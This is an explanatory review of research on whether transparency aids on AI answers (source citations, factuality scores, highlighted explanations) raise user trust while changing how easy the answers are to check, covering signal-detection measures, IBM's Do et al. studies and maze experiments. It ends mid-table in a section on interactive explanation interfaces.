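# Trust versus ease of verification: when transparency aids make AI outputs harder to check

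## What trust, reliance and checking mean, and how studies measure them

A transparency aid is anything an interface adds to an AI answer to show where the answer came from, how sure the system is, or why it gave that answer. The numbered links under a chatbot's reply are the most familiar kind. Companies add transparency aids so that people can judge answers for themselves, and researchers in human–computer interaction test whether the aids help people judge better. Their results conflict, partly because "better" can mean that people trust the system more, find checking easier, or catch more mistakes.

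The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put questions to chatbots about claims circulating online, including whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles III had intervened in London's affairs and voiced concern about Khan's policies, and gave links as evidence. The links led to fake news articles of the sort Full Fact often debunks. A reader who only glanced at the reply would see a claim with sources. To catch the error, they would have to open the links and recognise that the articles were fake.

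Correct answers can also come with links that don't fully support them. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and judged about nine in ten of them accurate. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37 percent of the correct answers under Gemini 2 and 56 percent under Gemini 3. Opening the links does not always show whether an answer is right. The Miami Herald reported that one page linked from an answer about the Bob Marley Museum gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year.

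Links, reference numbers and highlighting in the source text are forms of source attribution, which connects parts of an answer to the passages behind them. A factuality score is an automatic estimate of how well a piece of an answer agrees with a source, and an interface can show it as a number or as a background colour behind the words. Confidence labels show the system's level of certainty ("high confidence", or 87 percent). Explanations give a reason for the output; for an image, this is often a map of the pixels that influenced the output most. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. None of these directly measures whether an answer is true. For example, a factuality score for the sentence about King Charles could well have been high if the software had compared the sentence with the fake articles.

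### Attitudes, actions and test results

Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treated reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention may or may not lead to action. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers therefore cannot substitute trust ratings for records of what people did.

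| Term | Meaning | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's stated confidence in the AI system | Questionnaire or rating scale |
| Reliance | What the person does: accepting or rejecting the AI's answer | Accept-or-reject decisions |
| Overreliance | Accepting answers that are wrong | Accept decisions on answers the researcher knows to be wrong |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong | Trust ratings set beside the system's actual performance |
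| Rated ease of validation | How easy people say it is to determine whether an answer is accurate | Rating scale |
| Validation performance | How often people correctly judge answers as right or wrong | Judgements scored against the truth |
| Error detection | The share of wrong answers that people reject | Reject decisions on answers the researcher knows to be wrong |

Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, who defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. This is a measure of reliance, so it is not equivalent to a trust score from a questionnaire. Researchers use many different trust questionnaires, but most were written for other kinds of automation. When Scharowski and his colleagues tested trust questionnaires on AI, they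 found that trust and distrust were separate factors, so a low trust score does not necessarily mean that someone distrusts the AI.

Rated ease of validation is a participant's opinion of how easy an output is to check. It is the easiest of these measures to misread, because its name sounds like a test of checking. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) asked participants "how easy is it for you to determine the accuracy" of a response, on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant could rate this as very easy and still misjudge the response's accuracy.

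Some studies also log clicks, which show whether someone opened a source and for how long. Clicks are better evidence of effort than a rating, but they don't show whether the person checked the output correctly, because people may misread the pages they open. People also catch errors from what they already know, without opening a source.

From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and 8 reported under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. These counts overstate how common the stricter measures are in the field, because the review excluded studies that looked only at accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching to its answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, many of them crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead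 of a real one.

### Four outcomes and 100 answers

To score checking, a researcher needs a set of answers she already knows to be right or wrong. Each of a participant's decisions then falls into one of four cells, named after terms in signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
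| Answer is wrong | False alarm (overreliance) | Correct rejection (error detection) |

In a made-up example, a user sees 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Without an aid, she accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. With an aid, she accepts 67 right answers and 18 wrong ones from a comparable set.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 63 | 67 |
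| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Accuracy of her judgements | 81% | 79% |
| Error detection | 60% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Response bias, c | −0.51 | −0.99 |

Accuracy counts the right answers she accepted plus the wrong answers she rejected, which comes to 63 + 18 = 81 before the aid and 67 + 12 = 79 after. She caught 18 of the 30 errors before and only 12 after, but an experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that the aid made hardly any difference.

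Accuracy can rise even as error detection falls. If her habits stay the same but the system is right 95 times in 100, the aid raises her accuracy from 88.5 to about 93 percent, because she accepts more answers and nearly all of them are right. Her error detection still falls from 60 to 40 percent. As a system improves, overall accuracy depends less on whether people notice its mistakes.

The last two rows of the table, sensitivity and response bias, separate two things that accuracy combines. Suppose each answer gives the user an impression of how sound it is, and she accepts the answer if that impression passes a certain threshold. Right answers seem sounder on average, but the ranges for right and wrong answers overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*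 (2019) gives the standard definition, which measures this distance in standard deviations. At zero, the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied this framework, called signal detection, to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people who receive AI advice and, as in this example, counted following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm.

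Both numbers need only the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Without the aid, H is 63/70 = 0.90 and F is 12/30 = 0.40. Their z-values are 1.28 and −0.25, which give a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.51. With the aid, H is 67/70, about 0.957, and F is 0.60. Their z-values are 1.72 and 0.25, which give a d′ of 1.47 and a c of −0.99.

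So her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely dropped, and with only 100 answers, chance alone could produce a drop of that size. Her threshold for accepting an answer fell by almost half a standard deviation. Almost all the aid did was make her more willing to accept answers. If her sensitivity had stayed at exactly 1.53 and she had only lowered her threshold until she accepted 18 wrong answers, she would have accepted about 67.4 right ones, close to the 67 in the example.

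An aid that helped her tell right answers from wrong ones would produce different results. If she still accepted 63 right answers but only 6 wrong ones, accuracy would rise to 87 percent, error detection to 80 percent and d′ to 2.12.

The formulas give no finite value when a participant accepts every right answer or no wrong one, because z is infinite at 1 and at 0. This is a problem in experiments that show each participant a dozen items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids it by adding 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items before dividing the count by the number.

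Another difficulty with the four cells is that a user who accepts a right answer may already have thought the same. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide first, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Counting the first decision turns four outcomes into eight, and two of the newer measures look only at cases where person and machine disagreed. Relative AI reliance tracks how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and relative self-reliance tracks how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The design suits a doctor reading a scan, but it suits chatbots less well, since people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

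### Setting trust beside correctness

The user in the example would probably report more trust with the aid, but whether that is good depends on the stakes. With the aid, she accepted 4 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. She may not mind if the answers are film recommendations, but if they are drug doses, and accepting one wrong dose does more harm than needlessly rejecting ten right ones, the aid does far more harm than good.

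In other settings people accept too little AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, which covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it disagreed with a person, people adopted its judgement in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Taking 34 percent as the hit rate and 20 percent as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63 for these disagreements alone, which indicates weak discrimination and a tendency to reject the advice. On the hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. Berger and colleagues argue that taking more of the advice would have helped there, even if people got no better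 at picking out the bad advice. An aid that only raised trust would therefore have helped those participants.

Lee and See concluded two decades ago that designers should "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They defined overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, which leads to misuse, and distrust as trust that falls short of it, which leads to disuse. They also cited evidence that trust changes for reasons unrelated to quality. In one study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so.

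Trust can match capability on average and still not help a user decide which answers to accept. A user who puts her trust at 70 out of 100, in a system that is right 70 times in 100, looks perfectly calibrated, but she might be accepting and rejecting answers at random. Lee and See had two terms for what she lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. With a chatbot, trust has to vary even within a single reply. In the reply that Full Fact recorded, the part about Prince William was right and the part about his father was false.

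*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to measure calibration, even with care. XAI means explainable AI. In the study, 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Every assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. For each case, participants used three sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between such judgements and the AI's actual performance on the cases that participant had seen.

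Participants hardly distinguished the three questions. Their trust ratings correlated with trustworthiness at 0.93 and with estimated accuracy at 0.87. Their trust also did not move closer to the AI's performance over 15 cases. The measure cannot show whether participants recognized individual errors, because its benchmarks describe a whole set of 15 cases. A participant who left the slider at 70 every time would score well on a set where the AI was right about 70 percent of the time, even if she never identified a wrong prediction. To detect this, researchers would have to count which wrong answers she accepted and which she rejected.

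## The 2024 study in which source markings raised trust and made checking feel harder

In May 2024, Do and colleagues at IBM Research reported that source marks on an AI answer made people trust the AI more but rate the answer as harder to check. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had measured both effects for answers from a language model. They collected only ratings and did not count how many wrong claims people accepted or rejected.

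### One answer in nine versions

The researchers recruited 104 IBM employees in 20 countries through the company's internal Slack channels. The participants worked in sales, design, engineering, human resources and other roles. Nineteen had never used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ten used one every day.

All participants saw the same question, answer and source. The question asked which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. The source was a five-sentence paragraph from Wikipedia, which the researchers asked participants to assume was accurate. The researchers wrote the answer by hand and made about half of it wrong. It named two real films, *The Fighting Temptations* and *Austin Powers in Goldmember*, but swapped their years and called the Austin Powers comedy a documentary. It also wrongly listed as co-stars Missy Elliott, who according to the paragraph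 had performed on a soundtrack single, and Foxxy Cleopatra, the character Beyoncé played.

Participants first saw this answer unmarked, with the source paragraph below it. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the answer's accuracy, how easy it was to check, and their trust in the AI system that generated it. They then saw the same answer with eight different kinds of marking, one at a time, and rated ease and trust again for each. The researchers asked about accuracy only once because the wording of the answer never changed.

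Six of the eight designs showed factuality scores. Do and colleagues told participants that a part of the answer with a high score was likely to be correct. The scores ran from 0, in red, to 1, in green. There were three styles:

- colour behind every part of the answer
- colour only behind the parts that scored below 0.5
- a coloured underline and a printed number for every part

Each style had a phrase-level and a word-level version. At phrase level, one wrong word lowered the score of the whole phrase. At word level, "documentary" could be red while the film's title beside it stayed green.

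The other two designs showed source attribution. In the reference-number design, the researchers numbered the paragraph's five sentences and put the matching numbers into the answer, like footnotes. In the other, they highlighted the parts of the paragraph used in the answer. Participants always saw these two designs after all six factuality designs.

### Trust rose with all eight designs

| Design | Trust | Rated ease of validation | Change in ease | p for ease |
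|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 4.29 | | |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 4.74 | +0.45 | .03 |
| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22 | 4.53 | +0.24 | .23 |
| Phrases with printed scores | 3.21 | 4.38 | +0.09 | .63 |
| Every word coloured | 3.62 | 4.72 | +0.43 | .04 |
| Low-scoring words coloured | 3.49 | 4.88 | +0.59 | .003 |
| Words with printed scores | 3.54 | 4.32 | +0.03 | .89 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 | −0.48 | .03 |
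| Highlighted source text | 3.23 | 3.81 | −0.48 | .03 |

Reference numbers raised trust by 0.77 points and highlighted source text raised it by 0.60. For all eight designs, the p-value for the rise in trust was below .001, which means that if the marks had no effect, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand studies. Three of the six factuality designs also raised the rated ease of checking, and only the two source designs lowered it.

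Even with the marks, people did not trust the system much. The highest average, 3.62, is below the scale's midpoint of 4, so it is more accurate to say the marks reduced distrust. Participants rated their trust in the system, not in the answer, and a system that colours its own errors red is more useful than one that presents them as plain text. Some of the extra trust in the factuality designs may therefore have been deserved.

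This defence is weaker for the source designs, because they flagged no errors. The reference numbers looked the same beside false claims as beside true ones, but they raised trust about as much as the factuality scores did. Do and colleagues explain this with procedural justice theory, which holds that people's trust depends on whether they understand how someone reached a result, as well as on the result itself. On this account, the marks raised trust because they seemed to show how the system had produced the answer, even though the answer was partly wrong.

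Participants also preferred answers with source marks. They ranked three versions, with 2 points for first place and 0 for last. Reference numbers averaged 1.21, highlighted source text 1.17 and the unmarked answer 0.62. A company that chose a version based on these rankings would therefore have picked one that participants found harder to check.

Do and colleagues recommended either source design to raise trust and satisfy users, though they advised letting users filter the marks or turn them off. Their abstract includes the rise in trust from source marks but omits the fall in rated ease of checking. In the conclusion, they wrote only that source marks "did not alleviate the challenge" of assessing accuracy, which understates that fall.

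### Why source marks could add work

Citations usually save readers the trouble of finding a source. In this study, the source was a five-sentence paragraph that was on the screen even in the unmarked version, and the researchers had told participants it was accurate. The source marks added pointers between two short texts that anyone could compare directly.

The pointers also did not show where the texts disagreed. The table below lists the wrong claims in the answer, the reference numbers beside them, and the sentence of the paragraph with the correct information.

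| Wrong claim | Reference numbers beside it | Sentence with the correct information |
|---|---|---|
| *The Fighting Temptations* dates from 2002 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| *Austin Powers in Goldmember* is a documentary | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| *Austin Powers in Goldmember* dates from 2003 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Missy Elliott was the co-star in *The Fighting Temptations* | 1 and 4 | 3 |
| Foxxy Cleopatra was the co-star in *Austin Powers in Goldmember* | 1 and 4 | 1 |

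Suppose a participant wants to check whether *The Fighting Temptations* dates from 2002. She follows the numbers to sentences 1 and 3. Sentence 1 contains the year 2002 but is about the Austin Powers film, while sentence 3 is about the right film and gives 2003. To find the error, she has to read both sentences and work out that the answer swapped the dates. Without the numbers, she could have looked for the film's title in the paragraph and found the year next to it.

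The reference numbers for the claim that Missy Elliott co-starred are misleading. They point to sentences 1 and 4. Sentence 4 is about the soundtrack, but it contains Elliott's name, so a quick look seems to confirm the claim. The real co-star, Cuba Gooding Jr., appears in sentence 3, which has no reference number beside this claim. The numbers correctly show where the answer's words came from, but a reader needs sentence 3 to check whether the claim is true.

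The factuality designs made this comparison for the participant. A red "2002" meant that the year didn't match the source, and she could confirm that with one look at the paragraph or believe the colour. This may be why colours made checking feel easier and source marks made it feel harder. The results for printed scores are consistent with this explanation. The scores gave the same information as the colours in more detail, but they also put a number on every part of the text, and ratings of ease hardly changed.

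Participants' comments support the idea that the source marks added work. Do and colleagues report that people struggled to assess accuracy with the source designs because they felt "overwhelmed and distracted by them", but not how many people said so. They also didn't record how long participants spent on each version or where they looked, so this explanation remains a plausible reading of the ratings and comments.

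It would also apply less well to most real products, where the source is a long document or a web page behind a link. There, a number that leads to the right sentence could save several minutes of searching. The study removed that benefit and left only the drawback of the extra marks.

### The 87 who doubted the answer and the 17 who believed it

Do and colleagues also split participants by their first rating of the answer's accuracy, to see whether the factuality scores affected everyone in the same way. The 87 people who had rated it at 4 or below started with low trust in the system, and their trust rose when they saw the scores. The 17 who had rated it at 5 or above started with higher trust, and theirs fell, especially with the phrase-level designs.

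The researchers took this as a sign that the scores helped people calibrate their trust. People who had missed the errors trusted the system less after learning about them, while those who had noticed the errors trusted it more after seeing that the scores flagged them correctly. Do and colleagues connect this to expectancy violations theory, which predicts that people react strongly when something performs better or worse than they expected.

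The result for the 17 is encouraging, since they were the people most at risk of accepting a half-wrong answer. But 17 is a small group, and some of the change in both groups' ratings may have had nothing to do with the scores. People who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This would bring the two groups' ratings closer together even if the marks had no effect, though it can't explain why average trust rose.

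Do and colleagues describe the 87 as people who identified errors, but the group includes everyone who chose 4, the midpoint of the scale. Some of them may have found specific mistakes, while others may have chosen 4 because they weren't sure.

The researchers reported this split only for the factuality designs, so it is unknown whether source marks lowered trust among the people who had believed the answer. If the marks raised trust in that group too, they would have made those people's mistake worse.

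### What one answer and a set of ratings leave open

The biggest gap is that nobody tested whether participants could tell the true claims from the false ones. A lower rating for ease could mean that people checked less well because they got confused or gave up, or that they checked more carefully. Someone who follows the numbers back and forth and discovers the swapped dates has worked harder than someone who skims the answer, and may rate the task as harder. The colours may have felt easy because people accepted them without looking at the paragraph.

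All of the study's results also depend on a single answer. Most of the errors in that answer were details that the writer had moved from one film to the other. Source marks expose such errors poorly, because each wrong detail does appear somewhere in the source. The marks might have worked much better if the answer had included an invented film, since there would have been no source sentence to link it to.

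Later work with more questions suggests that source information can help under other conditions. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) used 30 questions and asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. For two of the three types of explanation, the better answer came with supporting passages and the weaker one with a warning that it had no traceable source, which is much more direct than a row of reference numbers.

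The factuality scores were also made by hand and were always right. Do and colleagues acknowledge that real scoring software makes mistakes. If it coloured a false claim green, the same design that made checking feel easy would make the error harder to notice. They make the same point about source attribution software, which can link a claim to the wrong passage.

The order of the designs could have affected both ratings. Everyone rated the unmarked answer first, and nobody rated it again at the end. By the time participants reached the source designs, they had already seen the errors marked in six earlier versions. Source marks may have seemed laborious compared with colours that showed the mistakes directly, which would explain part of the fall in rated ease.

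Trust may also have carried over from one design to the next. It rose to between 3.21 and 3.62 with every design, although the designs gave very different information. Perhaps any sign of transparency raises trust, or perhaps trust rose once, when participants first saw the system flag its errors, and stayed up. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected the marked versions to do better. A second rating of the unmarked answer at the end would have helped separate these explanations.

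The statistical evidence is also much weaker for the fall in ease than for the rise in trust. For the design with reference numbers, a rough 95 percent range calculated from the reported averages and test results is 0.05 to 0.9 points for the fall in ease and 0.45 to 1.1 points for the rise in trust. The researchers compared eight designs with the unmarked answer on ease and did not correct these p-values for the number of comparisons. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by eight, which gives about .006. All eight rises in trust pass this threshold, but on ease only the design with low-scoring words in colour does. Even if the two source designs were treated as a separate pair, with a threshold of .025, both would narrowly miss it on ease.

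Finally, all the participants worked for one technology company. Many knew something about AI from work or study, and they were rating a film trivia answer that had no consequences for them. People with a medical or legal question might look at the sources more carefully, or be less able to understand them.

### The 2025 paper and its new experiment

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, tested the factuality designs again in two experiments with 208 participants. The first experiment appears to be the factuality half of the 2024 study, because it has the same question about Beyoncé, the same number of participants, the same split of 87 and 17, and the same averages to the last digit. The new evidence therefore comes from the 104 people in the second experiment.

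Neither experiment included reference numbers or highlighted source text, so neither retested the finding that source marks make people rate checking as less easy. That finding still depends on the 2024 ratings.

The second experiment addressed some of the other limits. The researchers recruited 104 IBM employees who had not taken part before and gave 55 of them a question about human resources (HR) and 49 a medical question. This time they started with answers from a language model, confirmed that these were faithful to the source, and then edited errors into them. Software calculated the factuality scores by comparing the meaning of each part of the edited answer with the same part of the original. This is more realistic than scoring by hand, but the software could compare the faulty answer with a correct version of the same text, which no real product can do.

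| Design in the second experiment | Trust | p for trust | Rated ease of validation | p for ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.75 | | 4.81 | |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.67 | < .001 | 5.03 | .27 |
| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.38 | < .001 | 4.58 | .25 |
| Phrases with printed scores | 3.55 | < .001 | 4.51 | .14 |
| Every word coloured | 3.34 | < .001 | 4.23 | .01 |
| Low-scoring words coloured | 3.18 | .004 | 4.44 | .07 |
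| Words with printed scores | 2.94 | .20 | 3.57 | < .001 |

Trust rose with five of the six designs, much as before, but the earlier improvement in rated ease did not recur. No design was rated significantly easier than the unmarked answer, and two were rated significantly harder. Do and colleagues state in their abstract that people found accuracy easier to check when every phrase had a colour. The 2024 ratings support this (p = .03), but in the new experiment the difference was small enough to be chance.

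In the new experiment, colouring every word produced the result closest to the 2024 finding about source marks. It raised trust by 0.59 points and lowered rated ease by 0.58, whereas in 2024 colouring every word had raised both. So an aid can raise trust while making checking feel harder, even when it shows people which words are wrong. The same aid can also raise rated ease with some texts and lower it with others.

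People also preferred this design to no marks. When they ranked all seven versions from best to worst, colour on every word had an average rank of 3.94 and the unmarked answer 5.14. Colour on every phrase came first, at 2.56. As with the source marks in 2024, people's preferences did not reliably match how easy they found it to check the answer.

Do and colleagues suggest that the word-level designs did worse because there were more marks. The Beyoncé answer had 10 marked terms, the medical answer 17 and the HR answer 39. About a third of the marked terms were wrong, instead of half, so people had to look past more correct ones to find the errors. One participant complained that the numbers in coloured bubbles made the text hard to read.

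This fits the explanation that too many marks overwhelm people, but the evidence is not conclusive. If the number of marks were the main cause, the word-level designs should have made checking harder by a larger amount for the HR answer than for the medical one. People did find the HR answer harder to check overall, which the researchers attributed to its length, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of the designs depended on the answer. With only about 50 people per answer, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

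The second experiment again showed everyone the unmarked answer first, so the concern about order remains. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, avoided this problem by showing each of 148 IBM employees only one kind of display. Participants read four short biographies by ChatGPT and then answered several questions about their trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.22 with plain text and 3.23 with the doubtful parts highlighted in orange. The highlights also didn't help people judge statements about the biographies. People who saw highlights were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for plain text, though this difference was not statistically significant.

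If highlights raise trust only when people have just seen the same answer without them, the 2024 study overstates how much trust they would add in a product where every answer has them. Do and Geyer's result suggests this, but fewer than 30 people saw each of these two displays. The margin of error on the difference in trust is about half a point either way, too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one in 2024. They also didn't compare answers with and without source marks, and every version of their biographies came with a link to Wikipedia.

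## The case that transparency aids make checking cheaper

Supporters of transparency aids argue that people accept wrong answers largely because checking takes too much effort, so an aid that reduces the effort should help them catch more errors. For example, people can check the year of a film in seconds if the right paragraph is already on the screen, but many won't bother if they have to search a long report for it. Supporters blame the disappointing results of many experiments on the aids that researchers chose. Most of those aids gave people information about the AI's reasoning but no quicker way to check the answer.

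### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's recommendation. Suppose an AI answers that a maze has a way out. A person given only this answer has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take an extremely long time but checking one is quick.

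Fok and Weld argue that explanations should aim for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Even a bad AI can help with this if people can verify its answers. In one of their examples, a person labels 80 percent of images correctly and an AI only 10 percent. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and labels the other 90 percent herself, so her accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent. An explanation that lets her verify answers doesn't have to describe how the AI actually reached them, though much of the research on explainable AI has aimed to do that.

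Fok and Weld also listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, including mazes and trivia questions, they judged that the explanations allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 tasks, only three showed complementary performance, and in those three people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were published, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

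### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and tested this idea on 731 crowd workers. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation had taken about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check.

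Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

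| More overreliance expected with | Less expected with | Maze | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation | Highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions | Highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
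| Bonus of $0.01 per maze | Bonus of $0.50 per maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The differences come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. They appear to be log-odds. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze were almost six times as high without the highlighted path.

The first experiment had 340 participants. Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most work. The second experiment added 170 people who got written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted path. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them onto the maze step by step. People with written directions overrelied more than those with highlighted paths and about as much as those with no explanation. In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on hard mazes for two different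 bonuses and accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them more.

The third experiment included a design that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But this design needs software that can detect an illegal path, and a real system with that ability could look for another path instead.

In the fifth experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued the explanations. They gave 76 participants repeated choices between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. The difference was worth only about two cents, but it suggests that they valued the explanation for the work it saved.

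Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes after two earlier studies with a task closer to using a chatbot. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The researchers found no sign of a large effect and stopped early. They concluded that even five paragraphs were easy to skim, which fits their theory. But the evidence for the theory comes from a task they picked because it allowed large differences in effort.

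They also tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They left the AI unnamed, called its answers "suggestions" and did not tell people how accurate it was. This made it easier to isolate the effect of effort, but AI products often have a name, a confident tone and a professional look, which could make people less likely to check.

### When checking is worth the effort

A short formula captures the main point of this theory. A person checks an answer when

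p × L > C

Here p is the probability she assigns to the answer being wrong, L is the loss she avoids by catching an error, and C is the effort of checking. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a check always finds the error.

In a made-up example, someone asks a chatbot which hospital entrance to use. A wrong answer would delay her by ten minutes, and she can check the answer on the hospital's website in two. The chatbot adds a link to the right page, which halves the effort of checking but also makes the answer look more reliable.

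| | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the answer is wrong, p | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Loss avoided, L | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Effort of checking, C | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| p × L | 3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Does she check? | Yes | No |

So the same aid can make checking easier and also remove the reason to check. With the link, she would have checked if she had put the chance of an error above 10 percent, but her estimate fell to 8 percent, so she didn't.

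Whether she is wrong to stop checking depends on how often such answers are wrong. If 8 percent are wrong, skipping the check loses her 0.8 minutes on average, less than the 1 minute a check takes, so stopping makes sense. If 30 percent are still wrong, skipping the check loses her 3 minutes on average, which is more than the 2 minutes she spent without the link and much more than the 1 minute it would take to use it.

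*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a version in which people also decide how long to look. An error takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of still having missed it shrinks exponentially with time. A missed error loses c minutes later, and a found one takes R minutes to repair. Looking longer saves time on average as long as the share of answers that still contain an unfound error, multiplied by c − R, is greater than κ. This is the same rule as before, with c − R as the loss and κ as the effort.

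With Lijo's values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, people should stop when that share falls to 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. The next table applies his formulas to an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| | Time spent looking | Answers with a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| Aid halves κ | 7.9 minutes | 0.42% |
| Aid halves κ, and the user believes that only 1% of answers are wrong | 2.1 minutes | 4.2% |

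Supporters of transparency aids hope for the result in the second row, where the user saves time and misses fewer errors. If the AI became more accurate instead, people in this model would check its answers less, and about 0.85 percent of the answers would still contain a missed error until the AI became so accurate that checking was no longer worthwhile.

In the third row, the user spends even less time but misses five times as many errors as she would without an aid. If her beliefs were accurate to begin with, she misses more errors whenever an aid that halves the effort of checking also cuts her estimate of the error rate by more than half.

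Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. When he told the reviewer that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, instead of none. We can't infer from this how people would behave.

### Two recent tests with people

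*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better layout helps people find errors. Each of the 125 participants was asked to check ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Some saw ordinary text, and others saw the same steps in an interactive format.

| Format | Error detection | Time per solution |
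|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
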